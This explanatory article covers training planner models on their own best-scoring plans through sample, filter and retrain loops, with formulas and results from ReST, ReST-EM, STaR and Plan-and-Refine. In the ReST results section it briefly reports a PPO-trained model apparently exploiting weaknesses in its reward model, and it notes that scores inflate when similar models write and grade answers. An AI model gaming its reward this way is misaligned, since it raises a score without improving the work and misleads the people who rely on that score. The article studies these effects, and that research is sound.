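# Training a planner model on its own best-scoring plans: sample, filter and retrain loops with percentile thresholds

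## Planner models and the pipelines they serve

A pipeline is a series of model calls or tools that run in order on one input. Its planner is a language model that writes a plan, a short text setting out what the later steps should do. Its executor is everything that turns the plan into a final answer, such as a search tool and the model that writes the answer. The user need not see the plan.

Developers can improve a planner without human-written plans. They sample many plans for each question, run the executor on every plan, score the answers, and train the planner on the plans that led to the top few per cent of answers. *Plan-and-Refine* (Salemi, Samarinas and Zamani, 2025) describes the clearest published case, a question-answering system of the same name.

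### From one search to a plan

The simplest pipeline with a search step is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system searches a document collection and gives the results to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. Traditional RAG systems search once and write once (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*). If the search returns irrelevant text, the model has to work with it.

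Some questions are hard to answer with a single search. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) gives the example of who was older, Emperor Han-Wu or Caesar, and by how many years. Few pages are likely to compare a Chinese emperor with a Roman general, so answering the question requires finding dates for each man and then subtracting. A planner can list these steps and assign each one to a suitable tool. The planner in that paper can also revise its plan when an intermediate result turns out wrong.

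The form of a plan differs between systems. In *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026), the planner produces a graph, which it can revise as the work goes on. The planner in *AI-SearchPlanner* (2025) writes search queries turn by turn, then passes what it has gathered to a separate answering model. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole passage of reasoning as the plan, which a second model turns into a program or a numerical answer.

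### A plan in full

Plan-and-Refine has one of the simplest plan formats. The planner is prompted to split the user's question into at most five aspects that do not overlap. For each aspect, it writes a title, a search query, and a reason why a complete answer needs that aspect.

The later conference version, by Salemi, Samarinas and Zamani (2026), in *Plan-and-Refine in RAG*, prints two plans that the system produced for the question "Why is switching schools so depressing?" Leaving out the reasons, they look like this:

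| Plan 1: aspect | Plan 1: search query | Plan 2: aspect | Plan 2: search query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional impact | psychological effects of school changes | Emotional impact | the psychological effects of changing schools |
| Social dynamics | social impact of school transfers on students | Social and economic implications | the social and economic consequences of school changes |
| Social support systems | resources for students during school transitions | Educational opportunities and challenges | the educational benefits and challenges of school changes |
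| Educational system | the role of education in shaping individuals | Impact on individual students and families | the impact of school changes on students and families |
| Individual experiences | personal stories of school transfers | Philosophical and ethical considerations | the philosophical and ethical implications of school changes |

The reason given for "Social support systems" is typical: counsellors, support groups and online platforms matter because changing schools can bring on depression.

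A plan of this kind affects the answer through the search and through the answering model's prompt. The system divides a fixed budget of k documents equally among the plan's items, so a plan with |p| items gets k/|p| documents for each. For ANTIQUE, the collection of open-ended questions from which the example comes, k is 40, so a five-item plan retrieves eight documents per aspect, and a query that finds nothing useful wastes a fifth of the budget. The answering model's prompt contains the question, the documents, and the aspects with their reasons. It leaves out the search queries, so a query can influence the answer only through the documents it finds.

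The two answers show how closely the executor follows the plan. The answer from Plan 1 has one paragraph for each of five aspects: loneliness, new social groups, sources of help, academic pressure and the differences between students. The answer from Plan 2 is a set of headed lists that covers the cost of housing in a new school district and, under philosophy and ethics, the privacy of student data. The executor included data privacy because it was in the plan, though someone who asked why changing schools feels bad may well find it irrelevant.

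The full system then edits both answers, and a separate scoring model picks one. It picked the edited answer from Plan 2, which Salemi and colleagues attribute to wider coverage and factual accuracy. Another judge could reasonably have preferred Plan 1, so which plan counts as good depends on how the answers are scored.

### How much depends on the plan

*WebAnchor* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that answer hard questions by searching the web over many steps. When the first planning step was wrong, accuracy fell by 30.9 per cent on BrowseComp, 28.7 per cent on its Chinese counterpart and 23.6 per cent on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Part of that gap may come from the questions, since harder questions make both a bad first step and a wrong answer more likely.

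*Mastermind* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) provides a more controlled comparison by holding the executor fixed and changing only the plan. The executor, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, had to reproduce a known fault in a large code base. It succeeded on 23.5 per cent of tasks with no plan, 24.0 per cent with a plan from an untrained planner, and 39.5 per cent with a well-informed plan, which the paper calls the "soft oracle" condition. At least on this task, then, the benefit of using a planner depended on the quality of its plans. Well-informed plans also helped this executor more than the reference solution did, which raised its success rate to only 32.0 per cent.

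### Fine-tuning, temperature and score

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position it assigns every possible next token a raw value z, and a formula turns these values into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

τ is the sampling temperature. If the model is choosing between two tokens with values 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73 per cent at τ = 1, 81 per cent at τ = 0.7, and more than 99.9 per cent at τ = 0.1. As τ approaches zero, the model always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. The same question then produces the same plan every time.

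Salemi and colleagues set the planner's temperature to 0.7 when they want a variety of plans and to 0 when they want a single one. The answering model runs at 0.1, so its answers to any one plan vary little, and a difference between two answers is more likely to come from a difference in the plans.

Supervised fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on pairs of an input and a desired output. For a planner the input is a question x and the output is a plan p. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so as to reduce

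loss = −Σ_t log P(p_t | x, p_1 … p_{t−1})

Training makes each token of the example plan more probable given the question and the tokens before it. The model learns only to copy the examples, with no signal that marks a plan as bad, so the result depends heavily on who or what supplied them. When the examples are selected from the model's own outputs, the procedure is called self-training.

Selecting plans requires a score, a number that measures how good an output is. In reinforcement learning (training by trial and feedback), this number is called a reward. A plan has no obvious score of its own, so its downstream score is the score of the final answer it leads to. If E(x, p) is the answer that the executor produces for question x under plan p, and μ is the scoring function, the plan's downstream score is μ(x, E(x, p)).

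A part of the pipeline is frozen when training leaves its weights unchanged. In Plan-and-Refine, the answering model stays frozen throughout, and training the planner changes no other part of the pipeline.

### Reasons to train only the planner

Good example plans are scarce because people write questions and sometimes answers, but seldom the searches a system should run before answering. Lin and colleagues describe high-quality examples of search and reasoning as costly to collect and hard to scale. The training data in Plan-and-Refine contains only questions, without reference plans or reference answers.

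A stronger model can supply the training examples. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* uses OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to write complete examples and keeps those that pass a format check. This requires a suitable teacher, and a planner that only copies its teacher is unlikely to surpass it. Sampling from the planner itself avoids the need for a teacher, but the filter can then select only from plans that the planner already produces at least occasionally.

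The planner can also be small. Salemi and colleagues use Gemma 2, an open Google model with 2.6 billion parameters, and trained it on four data-centre graphics cards. Plans are short too. In experiments by Du and colleagues, the median plan was between 700 and 1,100 tokens long, while a single executor run could use millions. Training on the plan alone keeps the executor's text out of the training examples.

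Developers who rent a model from a company usually have no access to its weights, so they often have to train a separate planner instead. Du and colleagues used executors through ordinary subscriptions and trained an open model as the planner. The same planner improved the results of several executors. GPT-5.4 mini's success rate on held-out tasks rose from 45.0 to 60.0 per cent, and that of GLM 5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, rose from 58.5 to 71.0 per cent. They trained the planner on examples from existing coding agents and then by reinforcement learning, so the result supports separating planning from execution but is not evidence about filtering a planner's own plans.

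Freezing the executor also makes the results easier to interpret. If only the planner has changed, better answers must come from better plans, as Han and colleagues argue for their own evaluation. In one comparison, they trained planners by reinforcement learning, rewarding only the success of the final answer. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.5 to 64.7 per cent with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, but only from 71.2 to 71.5 per cent with the newer Qwen3-4B. The Qwen3-4B system was already much more accurate before training, so there may have been few errors left that better plans could fix.

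A frozen executor limits how much training the planner can improve the pipeline, because the executor may misinterpret a sound plan or be unable to carry it out. Some developers therefore train both. Yu and colleagues use a single model for planning and execution, training its first step in one stage and the rest of its behaviour in another.

### The cost of judging a plan, and the five steps

Scoring plans uses the most resources because the executor has to run each plan before its downstream score is known. Plan 2 above looks thorough, for example, but a reader can only learn from the finished answer what the executor did with the item on ethics.

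Each Plan-and-Refine run involves only a handful of searches and one answer of a few hundred words. Even so, trying 32 plans for each of roughly 2,200 training questions takes about 70,000 runs before any training begins. Software agents need far more computing per run. Du and colleagues allowed each run up to 15 minutes, so 32 plans for a single task could take up to eight hours if run one after another.

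The whole procedure has five steps:

1. **Sample.** For each training question, draw many plans from the planner, at a temperature high enough for them to differ.
2. **Execute.** Run the frozen executor on every plan to obtain a final answer.
3. **Score.** Give each answer a number and credit it to the plan behind the answer.
4. **Filter.** Keep the plans whose score reaches a threshold, for instance the 95th percentile of the scores for that question, and discard the rest.
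5. **Retrain.** Fine-tune the planner on the surviving pairs of question and plan.

One pass through these steps is a round. The retrained planner can supply the plans for another round, as in ReST, the 2023 self-training method that Plan-and-Refine draws on. Salemi and colleagues stopped after one round. The evidence on repeated rounds comes from models trained on whole answers.

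## The loop of sampling, filtering and retraining

Researchers first built the loop for models that write whole answers. These models train on the same text that is scored, with no executor in between.

### Expert iteration, STaR and rejection sampling

The loop is based on expert iteration, a method for training game-playing programs that Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), using the board game Hex. A neural network, the apprentice, suggests moves quickly. A slower tree search, the expert, simulates thousands of continuations from a position and usually finds a better move. In each round, the apprentice learns to copy the expert's moves and then guides the next search. In one test, a search guided by a trained network won 97 per cent of its games against the same search without one. The apprentice can improve only if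 the expert plays better than it does. Most language-model versions replace the tree search with drawing many outputs and discarding the bad ones.

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, applied a similar loop to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. The model wrote a rationale, a short passage of reasoning, before each answer. They kept the rationales that led to correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process until accuracy stopped rising. When the model answered wrongly, they gave it the correct answer as a hint, asked for a rationale that led to it, and left the hint out of the training example. Without hints, the model would learn nothing from questions it could not yet answer. STaR reached 72.5 per cent on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, against 73.0 per cent for a fine-tuned model 30 times larger. However,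 Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, found in preliminary tests that such hints led to many more solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning.

A single round of sampling, filtering and retraining is usually called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) sampled 100 solutions to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They discarded the wrong ones and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. Fine-tuning on these solutions raised the accuracy of LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, from 35.9 to 41.7 per cent, but did not improve the 33-billion-parameter version. The larger model solved the training problems about 89 times out of 100, but most of its correct solutions repeated the same equations, with only 2.8 distinct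 lists per problem, against 5.3 for the smaller model.

### ReST: one batch of samples, several filters

Reinforced Self-Training, or ReST, separates sampling from training. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues tested it on machine translation in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (2023) and scored each translation with a reward model called Metric X. They started with a model trained on human translations.

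A round starts with the Grow step. The current model translates each source sentence many times, and the reward model scores the translations. For IWSLT 2014, a German-to-English dataset, the researchers drew 100 translations per sentence at a temperature of 0.8, about 16 million in all. They added these to the human translations in the training data.

The second part is the Improve step, which applies a filter to the combined dataset:

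F(x, y; τ) = 1 if R(x, y) > τ, and 0 otherwise

Here x is the source sentence, y is a translation, R is its score and τ is the threshold (in this formula τ no longer stands for temperature). The model then trains to reduce

J(θ) = E[F(x, y; τ) · L(x, y; θ)]

where θ stands for the model's weights, E for the average over the dataset, and L for the loss on one example. The best results came from the ordinary fine-tuning loss. Because F is either 0 or 1, every translation that passes counts equally, however far above the threshold it scored.

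Several Improve steps reuse the samples from one Grow step. With scores scaled from 0 to 1, the filtering threshold rises through 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, and shorter runs skip the lowest values. Each step therefore trains on fewer but higher-scoring examples. A language model can quickly overfit a small dataset, learning its particular examples and doing worse on new ones. To limit this, each Improve step continues from the previous model at a lower learning rate, which changes the weights less. The model from the last Improve step then generates the samples for the next Grow step.

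Reusing the samples for several training runs avoids generating a new set for each one. This would be especially useful for a planner, whose plans take a lot of time or compute to score.

Keeping the human translations stops the model from drifting too far from the original data. The filter also removes human translations that score low. Plan-and-Refine has no reference plans, so it lacks this safeguard.

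In their main experiments, Gulcehre and colleagues used a single threshold for the outputs pooled across all inputs. They also tried a separate percentile for each sentence, with broadly similar results.

### Why a threshold above the mean should help

Gulcehre and colleagues argue that each Improve step raises the average score if its threshold is at or above the current average. Write V(π) for the average score of outputs from model π. If π₀ is the old model, τ ≥ V(π₀), and π₁ is a model trained on the outputs that pass, then

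V(π₁) > V(π₀)

Every output that passes scores above the old average, so a model that reproduces those outputs must have a higher average. Suppose four translations score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.5, and a threshold of 0.5 leaves the last two, whose mean is 0.7. A lower threshold of 0.3 would also help, leaving a mean of 0.6. Removing only the lowest scores always raises the mean, but a threshold at the mean also excludes every below-average output.

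The guarantee holds only if the new model reproduces the filtered outputs. A trained model fits them approximately, and it may behave differently on inputs it has not seen. A pooled threshold can also remove every output for a difficult input, and the model's behaviour on that input then depends on what it learned from easier ones. The guarantee also requires each output to have a fixed score. That is reasonable for translation, where the same sentence and translation always receive the same score, but a plan's downstream score can change from one run of the executor to the next.

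### ReST's results on translation

On IWSLT 2014, most of the improvement came from the filter. The rewards below are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training | Average reward | Distinct samples |
|---|---:|---:|
| Supervised training on human translations | 70.9 | 16 million |
| One Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 | 16 million |
| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 | 16 million |
| Two Grow steps, three Improve steps | 83.1 | 32 million |
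| Online reinforcement learning | 71.6 | 24 million |

Adding the model's own translations without filtering them raised the reward by only 1.0 point. Filtering the same samples added 5.9 points, and a second Grow step added 5.3. The second Grow step helped less on an internal English-to-Chinese dataset, where it added only 0.8 points.

Online reinforcement learning draws new samples continually during training. The version in the table used PPO, a standard algorithm, with roughly as much training data as one Grow step provides, so its score of 71.6 is more fairly compared with 77.8 than with 83.1. The PPO model also lost nearly 8 points on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, while ReST's BLEU score did not change. This suggests that the PPO model had begun to exploit weaknesses in the reward model, and that a better-tuned version might have done better against ReST.

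All the rewards come from Metric X, the reward model also used for filtering, so they show that the loop raised the score it was designed to raise. Human raters preferred ReST's translations to the supervised model's, but their ranking of the ReST variants differed from the reward model's.

### ReST-EM as expectation-maximisation

Singh and colleagues simplified ReST for problems whose answers a program can check, scoring correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0. Every threshold between 0 and 1 then selects the same outputs, so raising the threshold in stages would change nothing, and each round needs only one filter and one training run. They named the method ReST-EM because it follows expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical procedure that alternates between two steps.

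The derivation begins with a variable O, which equals 1 when an output is good. The probability that output y is good for input x is proportional to f(r(x, y)), where r is the reward and f is a function that is never negative and never falls as the reward rises. The aim is to make good outputs as likely as possible, which means maximising

log p(O = 1 | x) = log Σ_y p_θ(y | x) · p(O = 1 | x, y)

The sum covers every text the model could write, which is far too many to compute. EM therefore introduces a second distribution over outputs, q(y | x), and works with a quantity that can never exceed the one above:

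log p(O = 1 | x) ≥ E_q[log p(O = 1 | x, y)] − KL[q(y | x) ‖ p_θ(y | x)]

The right-hand side is the lower bound. It follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The bound is high when q gives high probability to good outputs and stays close to the model's own distribution.

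The E-step holds the model fixed and finds the q that makes the bound as high as possible:

q(y | x) ∝ p(O = 1 | x, y) · p_θ(y | x)

The model's distribution is reweighted by the quality of each output. With rewards of 0 and 1, wrong outputs get no weight and correct outputs keep their relative frequencies, so sampling from the model and discarding the wrong answers produces samples from exactly this reweighted distribution.

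The M-step holds q fixed and changes the model to fit it. If f leaves the reward unchanged, the new weights are

θ_new = argmax_θ E[r(x, y) · log p_θ(y | x)]

where the average is over outputs from the old model. This is a weighted log-likelihood: the training makes each output more probable in proportion to its reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, it becomes ordinary fine-tuning on the correct outputs. ReST fits the same framework if f equals 1 above the threshold and 0 below it.

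With exact calculations, neither step can lower the bound, so it never falls from one round to the next. Real training uses a limited number of samples and does not find the best possible weights, so this guarantee may not hold in practice. The guarantee also covers only the training questions, so results on new ones could still get worse.

### Applying the derivation to plans

*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the derivation with an intermediate text, the reasoning, between the question and the answer. The same model writes both the reasoning and the answer.

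The same mathematics applies when the intermediate text is a plan and a frozen executor writes the answer. In the E-step, each plan's weight depends on its chance of leading to a good answer. In the M-step, the executor's behaviour does not depend on the planner's parameters, so it drops out of the calculation. Only the log-probability of the plan remains, so it is enough to fine-tune on pairs of question and plan.

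Suppose a planner can produce only three plans for a question, and training fits the reweighted distribution perfectly.

| | Chance of a good answer | Plan's probability at the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plan A | 10% | 60% | 20% | 4% |
| Plan B | 50% | 30% | 50% | 46% |
| Plan C | 90% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Overall chance of a good answer | | 30% | 54% | 69% |

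Each round multiplies a plan's probability by its chance of success, then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. After one round, the mediocre Plan B is the most common because the planner initially wrote it more often than Plan C. Plan C becomes the most common only after the second round. A plan that the planner never writes would stay at zero after any number of rounds.

### Restarting from the base model

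ReST continues training the latest model. In every round, ReST-EM generates new samples with the latest model, then instead trains a fresh copy of the base model on them. It also leaves human-written solutions out of the training data.

Singh and colleagues compared the two approaches using PaLM 2-S*, a Google model for programming. Both did about equally well on APPS, the programming problems used for training, but restarting did substantially better on HumanEval, a programming test outside the training data. Repeated training on one kind of problem seems to make a model lose some of its wider ability, and restarting limits that loss.

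Other experiments support restarting from the original model in each round. Zelikman and colleagues also did this, to avoid overfitting. *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025), a paper on writing in a particular user's style, compared self-training from the base model with self-training from a model that had already been fine-tuned. On average, starting from the fine-tuned model gave only 96 per cent of the performance of starting from the base model.

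Restarting from the base model each round discards the previous round's weights, but that round can still affect the next through the training data. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) starts every generation from the same base model so that any deterioration can be passed on only through the text that one generation writes for the next. Similarly, a flaw in a planner's first-round plans can return in the third round if plans with that flaw keep passing the filter.

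### Capping the examples from each problem

A filter that keeps every correct answer favours easy problems. If a model solves one problem 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent of the time, 32 attempts at each will produce about 29 correct solutions to the first and 3 to the second. The training set then consists mostly of solutions to problems the model could already solve reliably.

Singh and colleagues drew 32 solutions for each problem in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 64 for each problem in APPS. They kept at most 10 correct solutions per problem. In the example above, this cap would reduce the imbalance from about 10:1 to about 3:1.

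*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) shows how large the imbalance between easy and hard problems can become without a cap. The experiment drew 192 solutions to each of 100 counting problems, 34 of which were hard for the model. Only 595 of the 7,961 solutions in the final training set, about 7 per cent, came from the hard problems.

A cap removes surplus examples from easy problems but doesn't add any for hard ones. To address this shortage, Yao and colleagues divide a fixed number of samples among problems based on estimates of how often the model succeeds on each problem and how strongly that problem's examples would affect training. Training progressed two to four times faster than when every problem received the same number of samples.

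### ReST-EM's results

ReST-EM raised test accuracy on MATH by 5.94 points for PaLM 2-S and 6.34 points for the larger PaLM 2-L. On APPS, the gains were 5.6 points for PaLM 2-S* and 6.4 for PaLM 2-L. The larger model gained slightly more on both benchmarks, unlike the largest model Yuan and colleagues tested. MATH and APPS are harder than GSM8K, which may have left the larger models more to learn. ReST-EM also raised the chance that at least one of several attempts would succeed.

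Part of the benefit came from the model's solutions being better training material than human ones. Singh and colleagues took about 5,000 MATH problems and trained one model on a single human solution to each, and another on a single correct solution from the model itself. The second did better, and they suggest this is because a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own.

They also tested whether several rounds are better than one large round. Three rounds on MATH reached 41.9 per cent, while a single round with three times as many solutions per problem reached 40.3 per cent. New samples from an improved model apparently helped more than extra samples from the old one. The difference is small, though, and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat their runs. In another experiment, accuracy fell slightly when the number of training problems doubled from 2,000 to 4,000,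 which they attribute to chance variation.

On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round. Test accuracy fell in the second, even as accuracy on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, because APPS has only 2,342 training problems, compared with 7,500 in MATH. Plan-and-Refine had about as many training questions as APPS, so a second round could have led to overfitting there too.

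### What work in 2025 and 2026 has added

The models in these early experiments are several generations old, but the loop is still in use. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) places it within a larger cycle in which models also gather data, evaluate progress and refine their answers. More recent experiments have mainly changed how often the model draws new samples and what the filter checks.

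#### Fresher samples

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, ran the loop in many short rounds. In each round, the model attempted 1,024 mathematics problems four times each and trained on its correct answers. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 23.6 to 52.3 per cent average accuracy across three benchmarks. Because the model changes during a round, some samples come from a slightly outdated version. Accuracy rose to 56.1 per cent when the samples were reweighted to correct for this, with a limit on the size of the correction. GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning that also uses wrong answers, reached 56.3 per cent.

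*Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) offers a theoretical reason for such close results. Fine-tuning on filtered data raises a lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective, and weighting the examples suitably brings the bound closer to the objective.

Chaudhry found a much wider gap with less data, after training Qwen3-4B-Base on 73 counting problems it could sometimes solve. One version drew 192 solutions per problem at once, and another drew 64 in each of three rounds, for the same total.

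| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Base model | 67.3% |
| One round of filtering and fine-tuning | 66.9% |
| Three rounds | 70.1% |
| GRPO | 77.8% |

As on MATH, three rounds did better than one with the same number of samples. The difference was 3.2 points, but re-running a test on another machine shifted the score by up to 2.3 points, and the three-round version also trained for longer. A single round produced no gain when the model gave its most likely answer.

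Several differences could explain why filtering nearly matched GRPO in one study and fell well behind in the other. Xiong and colleagues drew from about 860,000 problems and refreshed their samples throughout training. Chaudhry used 73 problems, set no cap on easy ones and refreshed the samples at most three times, while GRPO drew new samples 300 times. Chaudhry's result is stronger evidence against a small, uncapped version of the loop than against filtering in general.

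#### More demanding filters

Recent filters often check more than the final answer. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) trains agents that speak to a user while they work. The agent attempts each training scenario four times, and only attempts that pass every automatic check go into the training set. The checks cover whether the answer is correct, the format, the amount of speech, and whether the agent has spoken its private reasoning aloud. Attempts at questions that need several steps must also include at least two tool calls. The share of attempts with leaked reasoning fell from 61 to 26 per cent, and accuracy on the training scenarios rose from 64 to 74 per cent.

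*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for tasks in the physical world, uses the loop between two stages of reinforcement learning. The model from the first stage writes four passages of reasoning for each question. A language model rejects those that are incoherent, repetitive or poorly connected to the image, and the selection favours questions on which the remaining answers agree. As in ReST-EM, a clean copy of the pre-trained model is then trained on the selected reasoning. This copy enters the second stage.

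The filter can determine whether self-training helps or harms. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) fine-tuned Zhipu's GLM-4.6 on 1,181 examples of its own work on long tasks. Without filtering, the model's average score across several benchmarks was 0.205, lower than before fine-tuning. With filtering, it was 0.421. Both training sets were the same size, so the difference came from which examples they contained.

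Discarding every failed attempt can throw away useful training data. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) studied agents that repair software. Training only on successful attempts raised the share of problems solved by 2.4 percentage points. They then added the failed attempts and used a language model to identify the wrong steps, which the agent saw as context but was not trained to copy. This increased the gain to 3.7 points, bringing the share solved to 32.2 per cent. A similar method for plans would have to judge each item separately, but a downstream score rates only the whole plan.

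*Do not be greedy, Think Twice* (2026) is closer to the planner's situation because its scores are graded. The model extracts structured information from documents. It writes several passages of reasoning, each with a completed template, and the templates are ranked against the correct one using the benchmark's measure. The rounds continue until the best score stops rising. A newly initialised model then trains on the top-ranked examples from the preceding round.

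## Scoring a plan by the answer it produces

ReST and ReST-EM score the same text that the model then trains on. A planner trains on its plans, but each plan's score comes from an answer written by a separate executor model. A plan's score can therefore rise or fall because of something the executor did.

### The training set

For each training question x, Salemi and colleagues sample 32 plans from the planner, M_P. Each plan p retrieves its own documents, I_p, and the frozen answering model, M_G, writes an answer from the question, the plan and those documents. The training set consists of the pairs whose answers score well enough:

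D_plan = {(x, p) : x ∈ D_train, p ∼ M_P(x), μ(x, M_G(x, p, I_p)) ≥ α_x}

Here μ is the scoring function and α_x is a threshold set separately for each question. By default, α_x is the 95th percentile of the question's 32 scores, so about two plans per question pass.

The answer's score determines whether a pair enters the training set, but the set does not include the answer itself. The planner trains on these pairs with the ordinary fine-tuning loss, computed only on the plan's tokens, so training does not need to backpropagate through the search engine or the answering model.

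The loss treats all parts of a surviving plan alike. If a plan has four useful aspects and one pointless one, and its answer still ranks near the top, the planner learns to write all five. The item on philosophy and ethics in the school-switching example could survive this way. The filter also discards good aspects when they appear in a plan that fails for another reason. Over thousands of questions, these errors partly even out. An aspect that makes no difference to the score should be about as common among kept plans as among discarded ones, so training should neither encourage nor remove it.

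Salemi and colleagues reserve 10 per cent of ANTIQUE's 2,426 training questions for validation. Two plans for each remaining question make about 4,400 training pairs. With 64 pairs per step and up to 2,000 steps, the planner could train on each pair nearly 30 times, enough to memorise many of them. To guard against this, the researchers test the planner on the reserved questions every 100 steps and keep the version that does best.

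### How ICAT scores an answer

The scoring function is ICAT, a measure for long answers to questions that have no reference answer. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (Samarinas, Krubner and colleagues, 2025) introduced it, and all three developers of Plan-and-Refine co-wrote that paper. ICAT measures coverage as well as factuality because an answer could be accurate in every sentence and still mislead. The paper's example is an answer about the health effects of coffee that lists only the benefits.

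Plan-and-Refine uses the fully automatic version, ICAT-A, which works as follows:

1. A version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned for the purpose, splits the answer into atomic claims. Each claim is a sentence that contains one fact and makes sense on its own.
2. A search finds passages related to each claim in a document collection. In the original set-up it returns 10 passages per claim.
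3. A small model checks whether any of these passages supports the claim.
4. Llama 3.1 lists up to 10 aspects that a complete answer should cover.
5. Llama 3.1 matches the supported claims to the aspects.

If C is the set of claims and C_T the set of supported claims, the two parts of the score are

S_fact = |C_T| / |C|

S_coverage = (aspects that at least one supported claim addresses) / (all listed aspects)

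An unsupported claim adds nothing to coverage. ICAT then combines the two parts:

ICAT_β = (1 + β²) · S_fact · S_coverage / (β² · S_fact + S_coverage)

A larger β gives coverage more weight. With the default, β = 1, the score is the harmonic mean of factuality and coverage, which is low if either is low. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, of which the collection supports 12, and the supported claims address 7 of 10 aspects. Factuality is 0.6, coverage is 0.7 and the ICAT score is 0.65. Adding 10 unsupported claims to the answer would lower factuality to 0.4 and the score to 0.51.

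#### What the two parts measure

Factuality here measures whether a particular collection supports an answer's claims. Samarinas and colleagues found that GPT-4's answers had a factuality of 0.343 when checked against a fixed collection of web pages and 0.748 when checked with a live web search. Many of the claims that failed the first check were presumably true but missing from the collection. In Plan-and-Refine, the collection is ANTIQUE's set of 97,327 documents, which the executor also searches. A plan therefore scores higher if its queries lead the answering model to statements that those documents contain, even when the documents are wrong.

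The support check also makes mistakes. Its model is right 90 per cent of the time on a standard test of whether one text follows from another, but only 58 per cent of the time on a test of deliberately difficult examples.

Coverage depends on who writes the list of aspects. Samarinas and colleagues tested this on 50 questions by asking three crowd workers to mark which aspects each answer contained. They calculated the correlation between the workers' coverage scores and ICAT's, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

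| Version of ICAT | Source of the aspects | Matching model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---:|
| ICAT-A | Language model | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.161 |
| ICAT-A | Language model | Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 0.246 |
| ICAT-S | People | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.247 |
| ICAT-S | People | Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 0.422 |

Plan-and-Refine uses ICAT-A with the smaller model, the weakest combination in the table. Salemi and colleagues describe ICAT-A as the version that agrees best with human judgement, but these figures show the opposite. Samarinas and colleagues defend ICAT-A by pointing out that the workers judged answers against human-written lists, which were less complete than the model's. A better reference list might therefore raise ICAT-A's correlation, but they did not test this.

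A weak correlation on single answers doesn't rule out useful training, because random errors partly cancel over thousands of examples. Systematic errors don't cancel, and ICAT-A may introduce them. The planner lists up to five aspects of a question and the scorer lists up to ten, so training may partly teach the planner to predict the scorer's list. Samarinas and colleagues warn that scores can be inflated when the same or a similar model writes both the aspects and the answers. Salemi and colleagues reduce this risk by using Google's Gemma 2 in the pipeline and Meta's Llama 3.1 in the scorer.

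### The cost of 70,000 scores

Scoring the plans requires running the executor roughly 70,000 times. ICAT must then extract the claims from each answer, check them and match them to aspects, though the same list of aspects can be used for all 32 answers to a question.

Checking claims takes more separate operations than any other step. If an answer contains 20 claims and the search returns 10 passages for each, the small model must compare 200 pairs of texts, or 14 million pairs for 70,000 answers. Samarinas and colleagues chose a small specialised model over a large general one for this step partly because they expected developers to use ICAT as a training reward.

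Only one plan in 16 becomes a training example. The other 15 runs serve only to establish which plans were better.

The full Plan-and-Refine system needs more scores to train its other parts. Its editing model learns to turn a weaker answer into a stronger one written from the same plan, using pairs whose scores differ by at least 0.1. The model that picks the final answer learns from similar pairs from different plans. Salemi and colleagues sample eight pairs per question for each model, which adds another 70,000 answers in total, so the planner accounts for about half of the scoring.

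These costs arise only during training. Afterwards, a trained planner costs no more to run than an untrained one.

### Results with a single plan

Salemi and colleagues tested several versions of the system on ANTIQUE's 200 test questions. Every version in the table uses Gemma 2 and retrieval.

| System | Coverage | Factuality | ICAT-A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No plan | 0.5457 | 0.5904 | 0.5256 |
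| No plan, self-trained answering model | 0.5382 | 0.6054 | 0.5310 |
| One plan, untrained planner | 0.6318 | 0.5512 | 0.5556 |
| One plan, self-trained planner | 0.6543 | 0.5808 | 0.5832 |
| Sixteen plans, no editing | 0.6554 | 0.6017 | 0.5960 |
| One plan, sixteen edits | 0.6423 | 0.6073 | 0.5961 |
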